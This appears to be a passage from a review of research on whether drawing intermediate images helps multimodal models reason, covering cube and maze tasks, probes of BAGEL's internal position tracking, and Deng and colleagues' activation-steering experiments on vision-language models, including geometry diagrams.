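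A task with stacks of cubes gives a clue to why pictures help. The model sees a stack from three sides and has to work out another view. It almost always got the shape wrong when it wrote the new view as a grid of symbols, but got it right more than half the time when it drew the view. About half of these questions only required the mirror image of a given view, which the model could evidently draw much more reliably than write.

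### Mazes that need no drawing

Drawing brought no clear benefit in mazes or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. On questions about photographs of real places, it helped consistently with only two kinds of positional question. Wu and colleagues explain the results on grids with a limit on how much any record of the intermediate states can help:

reduction in uncertainty about the next step ≤ the smaller of A and B

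Here A is the information the record gives about the true state, and B is the information the next step contains about the state and the earlier steps. If the next step in a maze is one of four moves, choosing it takes at most 2 bits of information, so even a perfect picture can reduce the uncertainty by no more than that. A pair of coordinates may do so just as well. The formula shows where a picture cannot help much, but it does not guarantee that a picture will help elsewhere.

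In the maze task, BAGEL also did slightly better when it didn't write the coordinates down. To see whether it tracked its position internally, the team replaced every coordinate in the worked solutions with a special token and trained nonlinear probes to predict the missing coordinates from the activations at those tokens. On five-by-five mazes, the probes did no better than guessing on a copy of BAGEL with random weights. They did better on the ordinary model, especially in its middle layers, and were almost perfect after it had been trained on solutions with the coordinates hidden.

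The team did not change the encoded position, unlike in the work on Othello and the Manhattan taxi routes, so it is unclear whether the model used the position to choose its moves.

### Seeing a line and knowing when to draw one

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, intervened on the activations of six vision-language models as they processed images. To find a direction for "cat", they took 100 pairs of images that differed in whether a cat was present and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. They then added this direction to the activations at one layer while the model processed another image, and checked whether its output mentioned a cat.

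Averaged over the six models, adding a direction at the best layer produced the intended concept in 75% of tests for emotions and 59% for objects. It worked in only about 25% of tests for artistic styles and for abstract concepts such as justice. Subtracting an object's direction made the models mention the object much less often, although it was still in the picture. Visual concepts like these therefore affect what a model says, which the maze probes could not show.

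Deng and colleagues also conclude that models encode objects in a few layers and abstract concepts across many. They counted how often the model produced the concept, and on a scale from 0 (one layer has all the effect) to 1 (every layer has the same effect), objects averaged 0.07 and abstract concepts 0.43. But this contrast depends heavily on the measure. When the team instead measured how close the model's text came to the concept in meaning, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04, so both looked concentrated in a few layers.

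Their last experiment looks at reasoning in geometry, where adding a line to a diagram can make a hard problem easy, for example by creating two triangles that are easy to compare. The team built a direction from the difference between diagrams with and without such lines. Adding this direction made the models more likely to use words for relationships, such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", but not words for actions, such as "connect" and "extend". Accuracy did not clearly improve in the three models they tested on whole problems. The largest gain was 1.6 percentage points, and no model explicitly constructed a line in more than 15.3% of its answers.

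Deng and colleagues interpret this as a disconnect between perception and reasoning, in which the models register the lines as features of a picture and not as a means of solving the problem. But the result could also come from how they built the direction. Comparing two finished diagrams captures what an added line looks like, and there is little reason to expect it to capture the decision to add one. A fairer test would build the direction from solutions that construct a line and solutions that don't. If adding that direction made the models draw useful lines, it would mean that they could already use them and that the first direction had missed this ability.
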